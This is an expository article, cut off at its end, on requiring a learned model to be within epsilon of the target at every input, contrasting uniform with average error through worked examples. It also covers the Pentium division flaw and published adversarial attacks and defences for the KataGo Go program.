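# Requiring a learned function to be within epsilon of the true function at every input

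## What it means to be within epsilon at every input

Function approximation replaces one function with another that is easier to compute, store or analyse. Florida State University's *Approximation Theory*, a set of lecture notes, divides the task into building the simpler function and then measuring how far it is from the original. The original is the target function, f, and the replacement is the model, g. The model may be a polynomial worked out by hand or a neural network. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, and a computer adjusts the units' numerical weights until the network's outputs fit a set of data.

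There are two common ways to arrive at the number. One averages the error over inputs, so that a large miss in one place can hide behind small misses elsewhere. The other takes the largest error at any input. A requirement of the second kind fixes a tolerance ε (epsilon) in advance and demands that

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X,

where X is the input space, the stated set of inputs over which the promise has to hold. A single input with an error above ε is enough to break it.

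The survey *Optimality Conditions for Multivariate Chebyshev Approximation* (2023) traces the search for polynomials that minimise the largest error to Poncelet and Chebyshev's engineering work on parallelogram mechanisms. Today, control designers often replace a control law that takes a lot of computation with a faster neural network. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (Bemporad, 2026) explains that they need a bound on the difference between the two to guarantee that the controlled system stays stable and within its constraints. The largest error also matters in facial identification, in the numerical solution of differential equations, and wherever the inputs met in use follow a different distribution from the training data, according to *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022).

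### Measuring the error, with one example

The largest error has a standard notation, the uniform norm of the difference:

‖f − g‖∞ = sup |f(x) − g(x)| over all x in X.

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that none of the errors exceeds. The requirement is the same thing as ‖f − g‖∞ ≤ ε. Average errors need one more ingredient, a probability distribution P over inputs, which settles how much each region counts:

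L1 error = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dP(x)

L2 error = ( ∫ |f(x) − g(x)|² dP(x) )^(1/2)

The L1 error is the mean absolute error. The L2 error is the root-mean-square error, and its square is the mean squared error that most training procedures minimise. The uniform norm depends on where inputs may lie, but not on P, which describes how often they occur there.

In this example, the target is f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1, all inputs are equally likely, and the model must be a straight line. The University of Oklahoma's *MATH 4073 Homework 9* (2013) lists the polynomial x² − x + 1/6 as orthogonal to every line on this interval, meaning that its product with any line integrates to zero. Subtracting it from x² therefore gives the line with the smallest L2 error, x − 1/6. The error of that line is x² − x + 1/6, which is 1/6 at both ends of the interval and −1/12 in the middle. The mean square of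 this error is 1/180, so the L2 error is about 0.075.

Raising the line by 1/24, to x − 1/8, makes the error 1/8 at both ends and −1/8 in the middle. The mean square error rises to 7/960, and the L2 error to about 0.085. This line is halfway between the chord of the curve and the tangent parallel to that chord. Damelin, Ragozin and Werman (2018) prove in *On best uniform affine approximants of convex or concave real valued functions* that no other line has a smaller uniform error.

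| | x − 1/6 | x − 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (L1) | 0.064 | 0.076 |
| Root-mean-square error (L2) | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Largest error | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Within ε = 0.15 at every input? | No | Yes |

The line x − 1/6 has a smaller error than x − 1/8 by either average, but only x − 1/8 stays within ε = 0.15 at every input. The error of x − 1/6 exceeds ε only within about 0.017 of each end, on some 3.4% of the interval. Virginia Tech's *Introduction to Approximation Theory* says that extreme values heavily influence the minimax approximation (the model with the smallest uniform error), "even if they occur over only a small range".

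The same thing happens with eˣ on the same interval. Virginia Tech's *Introduction to Least Squares Approximation* reports an L2 error of 0.0628 for the least-squares line and 0.0723 for the minimax line. The largest error of the least-squares line, calculated from its coefficients, is 0.155, while Virginia Tech's *Equioscillation, Part 2* gives 0.106 for the minimax line. As with x², only the minimax line stays within a tolerance of 0.15 at every input.

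### What has to be fixed before the requirement is true or false

The claim "the model is within epsilon" is neither true nor false until we specify the target function, the input space, how to measure the distance between outputs, and the value of epsilon. Changing any one of these can change whether the claim is true.

Whether a line passes depends most obviously on the tolerance ε. Both lines pass at ε = 0.17, but no line can pass at ε = 0.10, because every line is off by at least 1/8 at some input.

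Whether a line passes also depends on the input space, which is easier to overlook. On the interval from 0.02 to 0.98, the largest error of x − 1/6 falls to 0.147, so the line that failed at ε = 0.15 now passes. On the interval from −1 to 1, the line that passed before is off by 2.125 at x = −1, and no other line meets the tolerance either. *Approximation Theory and the Design of Fast Algorithms* (2013) gives Chebyshev's result that the best polynomial of degree d − 1 for x^d on that interval has a uniform error of exactly 2^(1−d), which for x² is 1/2. An example in *The Chebyshev Equioscillation Theorem* (Mayans, 2006) shows that the flat line at height 1/2 achieves this, with errors of size 1/2 at −1, 0 and 1. Theorems about neural networks often use a large input space X. Berner and colleagues use the whole cube [0,1]^d, which contains every list of d numbers between 0 and 1, though many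 of those lists may never occur in an application.

When data are noisy, the true function needs to be defined carefully. In the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) names several candidates for the ideal predictor, including a fixed target function and the conditional mean, which is the average label among cases with the same input. Suppose the label at x is x² + 0.2 or x² − 0.2 with equal chance. The conditional mean is then x², and x − 1/8 is within 0.15 of it for every x between 0 and 1. But no model can be within 0.15 of every label, because the two possible labels at each input are 0.4 apart.

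The remaining choice is how to measure the distance between outputs. For a single number, the absolute difference is the natural choice. Squaring it would let both lines pass with epsilon at 0.15, because the square of 1/6 is 1/36. If a model has two outputs, each off by 0.125, it passes when the distance is the larger of the two errors but fails when the distance is the Euclidean length, about 0.177.

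When a function has very many outputs, whether it counts as accurate can depend entirely on how error is measured. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) considers a layer of logic gates and separates four ways to judge it: the fraction of its outputs that are wrong, the expected number of mistakes, the probability of making any mistake at all, and whether it is right on every input. In one of its examples, the expected fraction of wrong outputs is 7.1 × 10⁻²², yet the layer makes at least one mistake on 85% of random draws, and the expected number of mistakes is 427. The tiny fraction is no help to someone who discards a whole batch of answers after one error.

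### Continuity, compactness and the Lipschitz constant

Three properties of functions and sets recur in every result about uniform error.

A function f is continuous at x if small changes of the input make small changes of the output. Formally, for every η > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ η whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ.

A set X of real vectors is compact if it is closed and bounded. It is bounded if some number R satisfies ‖x‖ ≤ R for all x in X, and closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact only if it includes both endpoints.

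When f and g are continuous and X is compact, the error reaches its supremum at some worst input. Without the endpoints in the example, the error of x − 1/6 is below 1/6 at every input, but its supremum is still 1/6. On the whole real line, which is unbounded, the difference between x² and any straight line grows without limit, so every line has an infinite uniform error. Zhao therefore says that uniform approximation over all of space is usually too strong a demand unless one also restricts how the functions grow or decay.

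The Lipschitz constant puts a number on continuity. A function has Lipschitz constant K if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in X.

The Lipschitz constant of x² between 0 and 1 is 2, the steepest slope of the curve, and the constant for either of the two lines is 1. The square root of x is continuous on the same interval but has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope grows without bound near zero. Bemporad shows that if f and g have constants K_f and K_g, then the error |f − g| has a constant of at most K_f + K_g. That sum is 3 in the example, so if the error is 0.10 at one input, it is at most 0.13 at any input within 0.01 of it. A finite number of checks can therefore bound the error at infinitely many inputs.

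### What the requirement is easily confused with

The words "uniform", "epsilon" and "robust" all have other meanings in related work, so one kind of guarantee can be mistaken for another.

**Pointwise convergence.** A sequence of models gₙ converges pointwise to f if, at each input, the error eventually falls below any given tolerance and stays there. How long that takes may depend on the input. The standard example is gₙ(x) = xⁿ for x from 0 to 1, which tends to 0 at every x below 1 and equals 1 at x = 1. With ε = 0.15, the error first falls below ε at n = 19 for the input 0.9, at n = 189 for 0.99, and at n = 1,897 for 0.999. No gₙ is within 0.15 of the limit at every input, because for any n there is an input below 1 at which xⁿ is 1/2, while the limit there is 0. The requirement in this report is that a single model be within ε of f at all inputs.

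**Uniform convergence in learning theory.** Here the supremum runs over candidate models. Write R(g) for the population risk, the expected loss of g on a fresh input, and R̂(g) for the empirical risk, its average loss on the sample. Learning theorists speak of uniform convergence when

sup |R(g) − R̂(g)| over all g in the model class

is small, so that the sample gives a fair estimate for every candidate simultaneously. *Error Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Engression* (2026) bounds the expected value of just such a supremum over a class of networks. The phrase travels further still: *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to a random sample of data and again to a random sample of neurons.

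Each of these risks averages the error over inputs before the supremum is taken, so the supremum does not show the largest error at any single input. Even a strong guarantee of this kind can therefore lead to choosing the line with the larger maximum error. The mean squared error is 0.0056 for x − 1/6 and 0.0073 for x − 1/8. If the sample estimates every line's mean squared error to within 0.0008, it is certain to rank x − 1/6 ahead of x − 1/8.

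**The epsilon of PAC learning.** PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning also uses the letter ε, but there it applies to the average loss over inputs. A typical guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training sample ("probably"), the learned model's expected loss is at most ε, or at most ε above the best in the model class ("approximately"). Berner and colleagues contrast their own problem with this tradition, in which accuracy means an expected loss under a data distribution that is generally unknown. With squared loss and ε = 0.006, the line x − 1/6 meets the PAC standard and x − 1/8 does not, whereas only x − 1/8 meets a uniform tolerance of 0.15.

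**Robustness to small input changes.** Researchers call an input adversarial if a small alteration makes a classifier go wrong, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets out three definitions in use. In the notation used here, with x the original input and x′ the altered one, they are:

- prediction change: g(x′) ≠ g(x)
- corrupted instance: g(x′) ≠ f(x)
- error region: g(x′) ≠ f(x′)

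Prediction change compares a model's outputs with each other, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) points out that it doesn't use the true labels. A model that outputs 5 for every input is perfectly robust in this sense, but as an approximation to x² between 0 and 1, it is off by at least 4 at every input.

The converse fails too. If f has Lipschitz constant K, a model within ε of it can still change by up to 2ε + Kr between inputs a distance r apart, because the model can be ε above f at one input and ε below it at the other. With ε = 0.15 and K = 2, the model can jump by 0.32 between inputs 0.01 apart.

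The error-region definition is the closest to the uniform requirement, because it compares the model with the truth at the altered input. If the output distance is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, and the alterations may reach any input in X, then having no error region is the same as being within any ε below 1 everywhere. The 2019 paper sets this definition aside as typically not measurable, since true labels for altered inputs are usually missing. The same lack of labels makes it hard to check |f(x) − g(x)| away from the data. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* notes that the prediction-change and error-region definitions coincide for images when the model was right about the original and the altered copy still looks the same to the people whose judgement counts as the truth.

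### Variants

A relative bound replaces ε by ε|f(x)|, so the permitted error scales with the true value. It suits targets that range over many orders of magnitude, but it is strict where the target is close to zero. Neither line in the example satisfies any finite relative tolerance, because at x = 0 the target is zero and both lines are nonzero.

One can also bound the two directions separately, as Bemporad does, with one number for how far the target can rise above the model and another for how far it can fall below. For x − 1/6 these are 1/6 and 1/12, which is more informative than the single figure 1/6. When only one direction is dangerous, one number may be enough. For example, the chord g(x) = x never underestimates x² between 0 and 1, though it overestimates it by up to 1/4.

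The tolerance can also be a function ε(x) that varies with the input. If it is 0.10 on the middle half of the interval and 0.17 on the rest, x − 1/6 passes, while x − 1/8 fails at the midpoint. Bemporad uses such a function to bound the error of a model he has already fitted. He trains a second function to enclose the errors at the sampled inputs, finds the largest ratio of actual error to that function anywhere in X, and scales the function up by this ratio. The resulting bound holds everywhere in X and is tight where the model is accurate.

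The last variant is a weakening that many theorems adopt without comment. The essential supremum is the smallest number M for which the probability of an error above M is zero:

ess sup |f − g| = inf { M : P(|f(x) − g(x)| > M) = 0 }.

Berner and colleagues define their uniform norm as an essential supremum, which ignores any set of inputs with probability zero. If x − 1/8 returned 100 at the single point x = 1/2, the essential supremum of the error would remain 1/8, while the true supremum would be 99.75. For continuous f and g, the two are equal as long as P gives some probability to every small region of X, because an error above M at one input is also above M at nearby inputs. They can differ when P gives a region no probability. If inputs fall only between 0.02 and 0.98, the essential supremum for x − 1/6 is 0.147, so the line counts as within 0.15 "everywhere" even though its error exceeds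 0.15 at both ends of X.

The largest error in a finite test set gives an even weaker guarantee. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) distinguishes it from the essential supremum, which it expresses as the upper endpoint of the error distribution, and notes that the error at one more random test point may, with positive probability, exceed every error in the set.

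## Why a small average error does not bound the largest error

If a model is within ε of the target at every input, its average error is also at most ε. But a model with a tiny average error can still be wrong by any amount at some input, unless something limits how sharply the error can rise.

### The easy direction, and a counterexample to the converse

Suppose |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X, and let P be any probability distribution on X. Then

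∫ |f − g| dP ≤ ∫ ε dP = ε,

because the probabilities add up to 1. The same step applied to the squared error gives an L2 error of at most √(ε²) = ε.

For the converse, take a perfect model of x² on the interval from 0 to 1 and add a narrow triangular spike centred at 0.7. The spike has height 1 and a base of width 0.001, so the error of the altered model is

e(x) = max(0, 1 − |x − 0.7| / 0.0005).

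With all inputs equally likely, the three measures of error are:

L1 error = ½ × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0005

L2 error = √(0.001/3) ≈ 0.018

uniform error = 1

The line x − 1/8 from the earlier example has an L1 error of 0.076, about 150 times that of the model with the spike, but it stays within 0.15 of x² everywhere. The model with the spike is off by 1 at x = 0.7.

A spike of height 1 and base b has an L1 error of b/2 and an L2 error of √(b/3). Both go to zero as the base narrows, while the largest error stays at 1, so no formula that uses only the average error can bound it. Averaging a higher power of the error gives large misses more weight but doesn't change the conclusion. If we average the tenth power and then take the tenth root, the result is 0.39 for the original spike but only 0.05 for a spike of the same height with a base of 10⁻¹².

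Neural networks can produce this shape exactly. Many of them use a unit called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Three such units make the spike:

2000 × [max(0, x − 0.6995) − 2 max(0, x − 0.7) + max(0, x − 0.7005)].

A small average error does limit how often large errors occur. If more than a fraction q of inputs had errors above t, the average would exceed qt. The fraction of inputs with an error above t is therefore at most the average (L1) error divided by t, which is Markov's inequality. For the spike with t = 0.15, this bound is 0.33% of inputs, and the actual fraction is 0.085%.

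### Uniform error as the worst average

The average error depends on the distribution P, so a natural question is how bad it can get if someone else chooses P. The answer is the uniform error:

sup over all P on X of ∫ |f − g| dP = ‖f − g‖∞.

The easy direction shows that no distribution can give an average error above ‖f − g‖∞. By the definition of a supremum, for any η > 0 there is an input where the error is at least ‖f − g‖∞ − η. A distribution that puts all its probability on that input has an average error equal to the error there, so some distributions give averages as close to ‖f − g‖∞ as we like.

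A model is within ε of the true function at every input in X if and only if its average error is at most ε under every distribution on X. The uniform bound therefore still holds if the distribution of inputs shifts in use, provided the inputs stay inside X.

The average error can be large even without concentrating the distribution on one point, which may seem artificial. If the error is continuous, spreading the probability evenly over a small enough neighbourhood of the worst input gives nearly the same average. For the spike, drawing inputs evenly from its base raises the average error from 0.0005 to 0.5.

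A weaker guarantee is available when the shift is limited. If no region becomes more than R times as likely in use as it was under P, the average error in use is at most R times the average error under P. For the spike, this keeps the average below 0.15 as long as R is at most 300. Drawing inputs only from the base corresponds to R = 1,000 and raises the average error by exactly that factor. A small average error under P may therefore be enough for a developer who can justify a modest value of R, but a developer who cannot justify any value needs the uniform bound.

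### When a small average error is enough

The spike's error rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.0005, so its Lipschitz constant is 2,000. If we know that the error cannot change so quickly, a large error at one input must extend to nearby inputs, which raises the average.

To make this precise, let X be the unit cube [0,1]^d with all inputs equally likely. Measure the distance between two inputs by the largest difference in any coordinate (the max-norm), and suppose that the error function has Lipschitz constant K for this distance. Let M be the largest error, reached at x*, and assume M ≤ K. At any other input x,

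|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ M − K ‖x − x*‖,

so the error exceeds a level t < M at every input closer to x* than r = (M − t)/K. The inputs within r of x* form a cube, part of which may lie outside X. Even if x* is a corner of X, the part inside has volume r^d. Adding up these volumes over all levels t from 0 to M gives the average error:

L1 error ≥ ∫₀^M ((M − t)/K)^d dt = M^(d+1) / ((d+1) K^d).

The inequality cannot be strengthened in general, because it holds with equality when the error falls away from a corner at slope K until it reaches zero.

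In one dimension, the average error is at least M²/(2K). If K = 1 and the peak error M is 0.1, this lower bound is 0.005, so an average below 0.005 rules out such a peak. In ten dimensions, the lower bound is M¹¹/(11K¹⁰), which is about 9 × 10⁻¹³ for the same K and M. The average error must therefore fall below about 10⁻¹² to rule out a peak of 0.1.

| Dimension d | Average error needed to exclude a peak of 0.1 | Largest peak compatible with an average error of 0.001 |
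|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.43 |
| 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.66 |

(All rows use K = 1.)

An error peak adds least to the average when it is at a corner. A peak of 0.1 at the centre of the ten-dimensional unit cube adds 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much as the same peak at a corner, because it extends to both sides in every coordinate. Even so, the average error must fall below about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to rule out the central peak. The peak occupies a cube with sides of 0.2, which is only about one ten-millionth of the unit cube's volume.

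Other kinds of knowledge about the error can take the place of a Lipschitz constant. Suppose that the target and the model are both polynomials of degree at most n in one variable, so that their difference is too. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, write functions as sums of Legendre polynomials ψ₀, ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, scaled so that each has a mean square of 1. The polynomial ψ_k then never exceeds √(2k+1) in size. If the error is c₀ψ₀ + … + c_nψ_n, its L2 norm is √(c₀² + … + c_n²), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

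uniform error ≤ √(1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n+1)) × L2 error = (n+1) × L2 error.

The difference between x² and any straight line is a polynomial of degree n = 2, so the largest error is at most three times the L2 error. The line x − 1/6 has an L2 error of 0.075, so its largest error is at most about 0.22. Its actual largest error is 0.167. The largest error of the spike is 55 times its L2 error, a ratio that no polynomial of degree below 54 can reach.

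The factor also grows with dimension. For polynomials of degree at most n in each of d variables, it is (n+1)^d. With n = 2 and d = 10, it is 59,049, so the L2 error has to fall below 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ to rule out a peak error of 0.1.

This loss of strength between a pointwise bound and an average one can occur within a single method. In Nair and Ferrie (2026), in *Local tensor-train surrogates for quantum learning models*, the target is a trained model that runs on a quantum computer and is expensive to query, and the aim is a cheap classical substitute near one chosen input. They first construct a substitute from the target's Taylor polynomial, with the coefficients compressed into a chain of small arrays called a tensor train. Its error is at most a known number E at every input in a small cube around the chosen one. In practice, though, they fit a second substitute of the same form to n sampled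 values of the target. For this one they prove, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

expected squared error ≤ E² + Δ_n,

where Δ_n shrinks to zero as n grows. With E = 0.01 and unlimited data, this guarantees an L2 error of at most 0.01. Taken alone, that allows an error of 1 on one input in 10,000.

If the samples are uniform over the cube, the two substitutes differ by at most 0.02 in L2 error. Since both are polynomials, multiplying that figure by (n+1)^d bounds their largest difference over the cube. With degree 2 in each of ten variables, this bound is about 1,200, far too large to be useful.

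### What random testing can establish

Testing on random inputs has a similar limit. Suppose we draw N inputs independently from P and count a failure whenever the model differs from the target by more than ε. If an input fails with probability p, the chance that all N pass is (1 − p)^N, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if all N pass, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/N of inputs fail, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand passes bound the failing share by about 0.3%, and a million bound it by about 0.0003%.

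For the spike with ε = 0.15, the error exceeds ε on 0.085% of the interval. A thousand random tests have a 43% chance of missing all of these inputs, and a 95% chance of hitting at least one requires about 3,500 tests.

The size of the errors on the failing inputs does not affect this calculation. If the spike were a million units tall instead of one, all thousand tests would still pass 37% of the time. That model's average error is 500, so passing every test doesn't bound even the average error unless we know a limit on the error. If the ranges of the outputs and targets keep every error to at most B, and all N tests pass, then the average error is at most about ε + 3B/N, at the same confidence, but the largest error may still be B.

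More tests help, but the number required can be enormous. The ten-dimensional error from above, with K = 1 and a peak of 0.1 at a corner, exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 only inside a cube with sides of 0.05. The cube's volume is about 10⁻¹³, so a tester would need about 3 × 10¹³ random inputs for a 95% chance of finding a failure.

The rule of three also depends on P. A test run with no failures is evidence about inputs drawn the same way as the tests, and a different distribution can put far more probability on the region where the model fails. An optimiser that picks inputs for their high model scores can produce such a distribution.

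### Measured errors of trained networks

Ordinary training can also produce errors like the hand-built spike. Berner and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 22 layers of up to 50 units to approximate the one-dimensional function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x), using 1,000 noiseless samples at points drawn uniformly at random. The trained network had an L1 error of 0.0028 and a uniform error of 0.19, about 68 times as large. In their plot, the network is close to the target over most of the interval and clearly apart from it in a few places.

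They estimated both errors on 2²⁴ (about 17 million) random inputs. By the rule of three, at most about one input in five million has an error larger than 0.19, the largest found. The true uniform error could still be higher, but 0.19 is enough to show that a small average error does not bound the largest error.

The Lipschitz inequality would not have ruled out a large error at some inputs. The slope of the target is at most about 34. If the network were no steeper, the error would have a Lipschitz constant of at most 68, and an average error of 0.0028 would exclude only peaks above 0.62. The network may be much steeper. Berner and colleagues bound a network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layers' constants, which is over four million for 22 layers with a constant of 2 each.

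Their example adapts a target from Adcock and Dexter, who studied the training of such networks systematically. Adcock and Dexter trained ReLU networks of many widths and depths on samples of known functions in up to eight dimensions, and repeated each experiment 20 times with fresh samples. Training stopped when the mean squared error on the samples reached 5 × 10⁻⁷, or after 50,000 passes through the data. (A smaller set of runs in higher precision had stricter limits.)

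Two networks with 20 hidden layers were trained on noiseless data until they reached the stopping threshold, a root-mean-square error of about 0.0007 at the sampled points. Both still had large errors between the samples, because the training objective did not penalize errors there. The network with 200 units per layer had a spike near x = 0.2334, and the one with 800 units per layer had spikes throughout the interval.

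The evidence about pointwise error comes from these two networks, and it doesn't show how common such spikes are. Adcock and Dexter chose the relative L2 error as their main measure because it applies equally to smooth and discontinuous targets. Most of the networks they trained were stable, but even by this average measure the networks were much less accurate than theory allows. On one very smooth function of eight variables, they never got beyond three correct digits, while a polynomial method given the same samples reached nearly eight.

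Berner and colleagues prove that some networks cannot be recovered to high accuracy at every input without an enormous number of samples. In their experiments, networks trained to imitate other networks also had larger maximum errors than average errors.

### The Pentium division flaw

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his computer was getting some reciprocals wrong. He traced the errors to the division circuit of Intel's new Pentium processor. The circuit used a lookup table to compute each quotient, and some of the table's entries were missing. Most divisions never used those entries and came out right.

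The best-known failure is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. The correct answer is 1.33382, but the flawed chip returned 1.33374, which is wrong from the fifth significant digit on. The relative error is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, although the chip was supposed to be accurate to at least 15 digits.

Intel's white paper on the flaw, published that November, put the rate of wrong results at about one in nine billion for random pairs of numbers. Even if every wrong result were as bad as this one, the average relative error over random pairs would be only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. A tester would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once.

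Intel defended the chip by citing average use. Assuming about a thousand divisions a day, it estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong result once in 27,000 years. In December, IBM, which sold computers with the chip, countered that the numbers in real spreadsheets are not random and would trigger the flaw about once in 100 million divisions, and that a busy user might perform over four million divisions a day. On those assumptions, the user would get a wrong result every 24 days.

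The two companies agreed about what the chip did but disagreed about which inputs people would give it and how often. An average error could not settle that disagreement, but a bound on the error of every division would have made it irrelevant. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. On 20 December it agreed to replace the chip for anyone who asked, and it took a charge of $475 million.

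### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Nicely found the Pentium flaw by accident, but researchers have deliberately searched for inputs on which a very strong Go program fails. The best Go programs are far better than any human on average, so if average strength were enough to remove bad mistakes, Go would be a good place to see it.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position, and its own search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights and played weaker versions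 of KataGo first.

The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and most amateurs can beat it. It wins by steering KataGo into surrounding a group of stones with a ring-shaped chain. KataGo then fails to detect that the chain is about to be captured. Human experts learned to use this strategy without a computer's help and beat several other superhuman programs with it.

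These experiments count lost games and do not measure |f − g|. But if we take the target to be a position's result under best play, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, then a program that is nearly certain of winning a lost position has an error close to 1 there. KataGo rarely meets such rings when it plays itself, so they contribute little to its average error in training. The adversary changes the distribution of positions so that these rings become common.

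Several groups of defences have followed. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three of them:

- **Studying known attacks.** Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started a small share of its training games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and went through nine rounds of this.
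- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. After the nine rounds, for example, the program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had already trained against. So Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against each defended program. FAR.AI, the research organisation where several of them work, gives further results in *Beyond the Board* and on its page *Iterated adversarial training*.

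| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
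| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. FAR.AI's page *Positional adversarial training* describes how KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason. It plays as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. *Vision transformer* reports that the vision transformer played at just below superhuman strength but was still vulnerable to the original ring attack.

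More search reduces the attackers' success, sometimes sharply, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on known attacks may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But each defence was trained on particular examples, and attackers could get past it by slightly changing the size or position of the ring. Human players can handle these variants about equally easily. The new attacks also needed little computing power compared with the defences. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent.

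KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to its training in February 2024, and the May 2024 network in the table is the result. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited the attacks on KataGo as a sign that programs trained by self-play are imperfect.

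## When a model within the tolerance exists

No straight line is within 0.1 of x² at every input between 0 and 1, but some polynomial is, because x² is itself a polynomial. Whether a suitable model exists therefore depends on which models we allow, and the question can be understood in two ways.

The density question concerns families with no limit on model size, such as all polynomials or all neural networks. A family is dense in a set of targets if, for every f in the set and every ε > 0, it contains a model g with ‖f − g‖∞ ≤ ε. In a survey of density theorems, Pinkus (2021) describes density as the first question asked in approximation theory.

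The fixed-class question concerns one model class, such as straight lines, and one value of ε. Most practical cases are of this kind, because memory and computing time limit the model's size and the application sets the tolerance. A density theorem guarantees that some member of the family is close enough, but it cannot settle these cases because that member may be too large to build.

### The Weierstrass and universal approximation theorems

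Karl Weierstrass proved the first significant density theorem in 1885, at the age of 70. In the modern form that Pinkus gives, it says that for every continuous f on an interval [a, b] and every ε > 0 there is a polynomial p with

|f(x) − p(x)| < ε for all x in [a, b].

Neural networks have a theorem of the same kind. A network with one hidden layer of m units computes

g(x) = c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + c_mσ(a_m·x + b_m),

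where σ is a fixed function called the activation and the a's, b's and c's are the weights. The universal approximation theorem has three conditions: the target f is continuous, the input space X is compact, and σ is continuous but not a polynomial. Then for every ε > 0 there are a number m and weights for which |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε at every x in X.

George Cybenko proved this in 1989 for continuous sigmoid activations, which rise from 0 to 1. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar theorem the same year. Leshno, Lin and colleagues introduced the condition on the activation in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (1993) and showed that most earlier conditions were special cases of it.

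It is easy to see why polynomials fail. If σ is a polynomial of degree k, then g is a polynomial of degree at most k, however many units it has. With σ(t) = t², every such network is a quadratic, and by Chebyshev's result for powers of x it is off from x³ by at least 1/4 somewhere between −1 and 1. A second hidden layer removes the obstacle. The first layer can produce x and x², because x = ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²)/4, and the second can then produce

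x³ = ((x² + x)² − (x² − x)²)/4

exactly. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves a general version for feedforward networks whose components satisfy a technical condition called definability: they are universal exactly when they contain a nonlinearity that is more than a straight line.

Extra depth does not always make up for having too few units per layer, though. In a ReLU network with one input and one unit per layer, each layer's output either never increases or never decreases as its input grows, so the same is true of the whole network, however many layers it has. The function x² takes the values 1, 0 and 1 at −1, 0 and 1, so any such network is off by at least 1/2 at one of these inputs. For d inputs, a ReLU network needs at least d + 1 units per layer if only its depth may grow, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2025) recall in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem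 for Neural Networks*.

### Building a network knot by knot

In one dimension, we can prove the theorem for ReLU networks by writing down the weights. Let f be continuous on the interval from 0 to 1. We divide the interval into n equal pieces of length h = 1/n and call their endpoints knots. The model g agrees with f at the knots and is linear between neighbouring knots.

The function g can meet any tolerance ε because f, being continuous on a compact set, is uniformly continuous. There is therefore a single δ > 0 such that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε whenever x and x′ are at most δ apart. If n is large enough that h ≤ δ, then for any x between two neighboring knots, the values of f at those knots are within ε of f(x). Since g(x) is a weighted average of those two values, it is also within ε of f(x).

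To write g as a network, let sᵢ be the slope of the segment that starts at the knot ih. Then

g(x) = f(0) + s₀ max(0, x) + Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁) max(0, x − ih), summed over i from 1 to n − 1.

The network has one ReLU unit for each knot except the last. Each unit outputs zero to the left of its knot and changes the network's slope to the right.

For x², the segment over a piece that starts at a lies above the curve by (x − a)(a + h − x). This is largest in the middle of the piece, where it equals h²/4. With h = 0.2, five units give a model within 0.01 of x² everywhere:

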